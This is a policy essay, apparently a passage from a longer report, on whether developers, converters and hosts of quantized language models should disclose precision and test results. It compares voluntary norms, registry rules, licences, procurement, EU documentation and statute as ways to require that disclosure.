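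If a company builds a hobbyist's quantized model into a product, the company should pay for fuller tests. The hobbyist shouldn't face a large bill just because the model became popular.

The conversion software could prevent some failures before upload. As Patodiya explains, llama.cpp already blocks conversion to its very lowest-bit formats without an importance matrix, but exempts Q2_K and the Q3_K mixtures by design. All the broken files use those exempt formats. Blocking them too would also prevent some builds that work, such as the uncalibrated 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, so a warning would probably be better.

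### A developer's official 4-bit release

If a developer releases a 16-bit model with 25 benchmark scores, along with a 4-bit build that it calls "nearly identical", it should publish results for both builds on the same questions, including refusals. This would cost very little compared with training the model. If the developer trained the model to run at 4 bits, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking, it only needs to say that the scores are for the 4-bit weights.

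For ordinary capability, requiring developers to test quantized models and publish the results is better than requiring a minimum score. Suppose a quantized model scores four points lower than the original on long documents. With a disclosure rule, the developer would publish the figure and users would decide whether to use the model, but with a minimum score, the developer might have to withdraw it. People who only write short emails would then lose a model that suited them, and many would download an untested conversion instead.

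Refusals are different, because the people harmed by a dangerous answer never agreed to the trade-off. If a developer relies on refusals to keep a model's risk acceptable, it should have to show that they still work in each official build. This requirement would help most with hosted models, because their users can't train the refusals out.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the computation threshold applies only to modifications by other companies. The developer's existing duties under the AI Act would therefore cover the 4-bit build too.

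### A host that changes precision overnight

Suppose a host runs a model at FP8 on Monday and switches to FP4 on Tuesday because demand has risen. Its customers send the same prompts and pay the same prices, but a tool that worked on Monday may now make more mistakes.

Public scores would be slow to show the effect of switching to a lower-precision version of a model. OpenRouter's scores are averages over the previous 32 days. If the switch lowered the true score by 10 points and each day counted equally, the published average would fall by about 0.3 points after one day and 2.2 after a week. A small loss might never be noticed, even if it lasted.

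The host should therefore announce the change when it happens. The simplest way would be to attach a build identifier to every answer, so that customers could see which ones came from the FP4 version. If the switch was urgent, the host could test the new build afterwards, as long as it marked the build as untested. Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) similarly calls for rules on when organisations must re-evaluate systems already in use. A change of precision would be an obvious reason to re-evaluate.

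Even if such changes rarely matter, as hosts may argue, customers whose tasks do suffer need to know about them. Together AI, which sells access to open models, tells customers that the loss from FP8 is too small to measure for most chat workloads, and calls the loss from well-made 4-bit versions "barely noticeable (depending on the task)". Published tests are broadly consistent with this for average scores. If the loss is so small, a host has little to fear from disclosing it.

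A better reason for hesitation is that customers may misread the label. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash to run at 4 bits, and *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* found signs that FP4 versions of V4 Flash performed much more consistently than those of GLM 5.2. A customer who saw one host listed at FP4 and another at FP8 might pay more for FP8 and gain nothing. Hosts should therefore also state the precision at which the developer released the model or for which it trained the model.

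### What interested parties have proposed

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, August 2026) recommends that evaluations name the precision and configuration of the model tested, that quantized builds have their own bias tests, and that those tests include open-ended writing in several languages. Ferrara doesn't expect better quantization methods alone to solve the problem, since they are designed only to preserve capability.

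The article relied on early results that the later paper partly overturned. The request to name the configuration doesn't depend on those results, since readers need to know which build a score belongs to even if quantization does no harm. The case for requiring open-ended tests is now narrower. It is good below 3 bits, weak for llama.cpp builds at 4 bits and above, and uncertain in between. Ferrara also gives a reason not to require any particular remedy. Having a model reason before it answers roughly halved the effect in some model families and did nothing in others.

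Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, wants a much shorter list. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault proposes that developers of base models publish a fact sheet with the training data cutoff date, the release date, the supported languages, the company's headquarters location and links to its terms of service. Benchmark scores could be a sixth item if the tests are well established and cheap to run. The list omits precision, so a developer could comply with scores from a 16-bit build while most of its users ran a 4-bit one.

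Perault worries mainly that large companies can afford to comply and startups can't, especially if mistakes bring penalties. Perault also makes a constitutional argument, saying that American courts mostly allow the government to compel commercial disclosures only if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not "unduly burdensome". Perault cites rulings against two California laws, one that required companies to assess risks to children and another that required social media companies to report on their moderation policies.

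Disclosing precision passes this test more easily than almost any other disclosure a legislator might require, because precision is a fact about the product and takes one line to state. A duty to run thousands of test questions would be more open to challenge as a burden, and a duty to predict a build's social effects would be close to what the courts rejected. Perault would also limit disclosures by companies that modify a model to facts they know. A converter knows the precision and the recipe it used, so the proposal's reasoning supports adding both to the list.

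The European Commission doesn't want those who make small modifications to a model to take on the full duties of a provider. A short form covering only the converter's own changes would be consistent with that.

Open-model groups have asked for lighter duties on small projects and more information from large developers. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* called for proportional requirements that treat open-source development separately. Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and two other groups also signed it. In March 2025, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* said a draft of the Code of Practice had weakened transparency in ways that worried smaller actors. These positions are consistent because small companies depend on information from large developers. Hugging Face runs the largest registry discussed here, so it has an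 interest in how much work registries have to do.

Some users think developers should disclose more about the quantized builds they already publish. In *Open weights are not open source*, point.free complains that developers rarely release the recipes behind their official quantized builds, and that there is no shared vocabulary for describing such a recipe.

### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | Cost | Who it covers | Enforcement | Best use |
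| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary norm | Very low | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Reputation only | Agreeing on field names and test methods |
| Registry rule | Low | Every file on the site | Strong, because the site controls uploads | Recipe and basic check |
| Licence terms | Cheap to write, expensive to police | Users of one developer's model | The developer has to pursue violators | Rules on using the model's name |
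| Public procurement | Moderate for bidders | Suppliers to government | Strong, through the contract | Tests on the buyer's own tasks |
| Amended EU form | Low | Developers who use the form | Moderate, through the AI Office | Precision of each version and of the tested build |
| Statute | Highest | Every company within its scope | Strong but slow | Precision of paid services |

Voluntary norms are the quickest to introduce. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A guide like this is a good place for advice on recording precision, but nobody has to follow it. Of the 305 Ollama files that Patodiya tested, 26 still lacked tokenizer information two years after llama.cpp's developers had identified the problem and fixed their converter.

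For downloadable files, registry rules would improve disclosure the most. A site can enforce them with software, without knowing who the uploader is or which country's law applies. Volunteers might move to another site if the disclosure form were long, so a registry should block only files that don't work and mark missing entries as "not stated".

Licences are a less precise way to prevent poor hosting. MiniMax banned commercial use of M2.7 without written permission, and Lee justified this partly by pointing to hosts that had quantized the model too aggressively, used the wrong template or silently swapped it for another. The ban also affects companies that run the model well. Several users suggested that MiniMax should instead control its trademark and let a host use the name only if the service met certain conditions, such as at least 8 bits per weight.

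The trademark idea addresses the problem more directly, because the harm comes from selling a poor build under the name of a good model. But a fixed 8-bit minimum would exclude good 4-bit builds. Requiring the precision as part of the name, as in "M2.7, 4-bit", would prevent most of the confusion. A developer that sells its own hosted version also has a commercial reason to be strict with competitors, so it isn't an ideal regulator.

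Government buyers could require disclosure without a new law. Their contracts for hosted models could require the host to state the model's precision, give notice of changes and let the agency inspect its records. A host that had built a system to report this to one customer could tell the others at little extra cost. Small hosts might struggle with long tender documents, so the request should be short.

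Amending the EU's documentation form would be easy too. It needs one field for the precision of each listed version and another for which version produced the test scores. Downstream providers should receive this information as well as the authorities. But the change wouldn't cover the many open models that are exempt from the documentation rules, or most independent converters.

A statute makes the most sense for paid hosts, because registry rules don't apply to them and customers can't check their claims. It could require hosts to state the precision of the weights and cache, announce changes and keep dated records. It would need to require tests only from hosts that advertise a level of performance, and it could exempt volunteers.

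The law would also need a way to verify what hosts declare. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that transparency often isn't enough without verification, and suggests that some information could go only to an agency or a trusted auditor. That would suit server records, which a host may not want competitors to see. The report also advises California to align new rules with those elsewhere so that companies don't have to repeat the same work.

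Legislators should avoid writing a list of number formats into the statute. OpenRouter had to add three formats to its list between June and November 2026, and a legislature would take much longer to make such changes. The law could refer to a list that a standards body keeps up to date.
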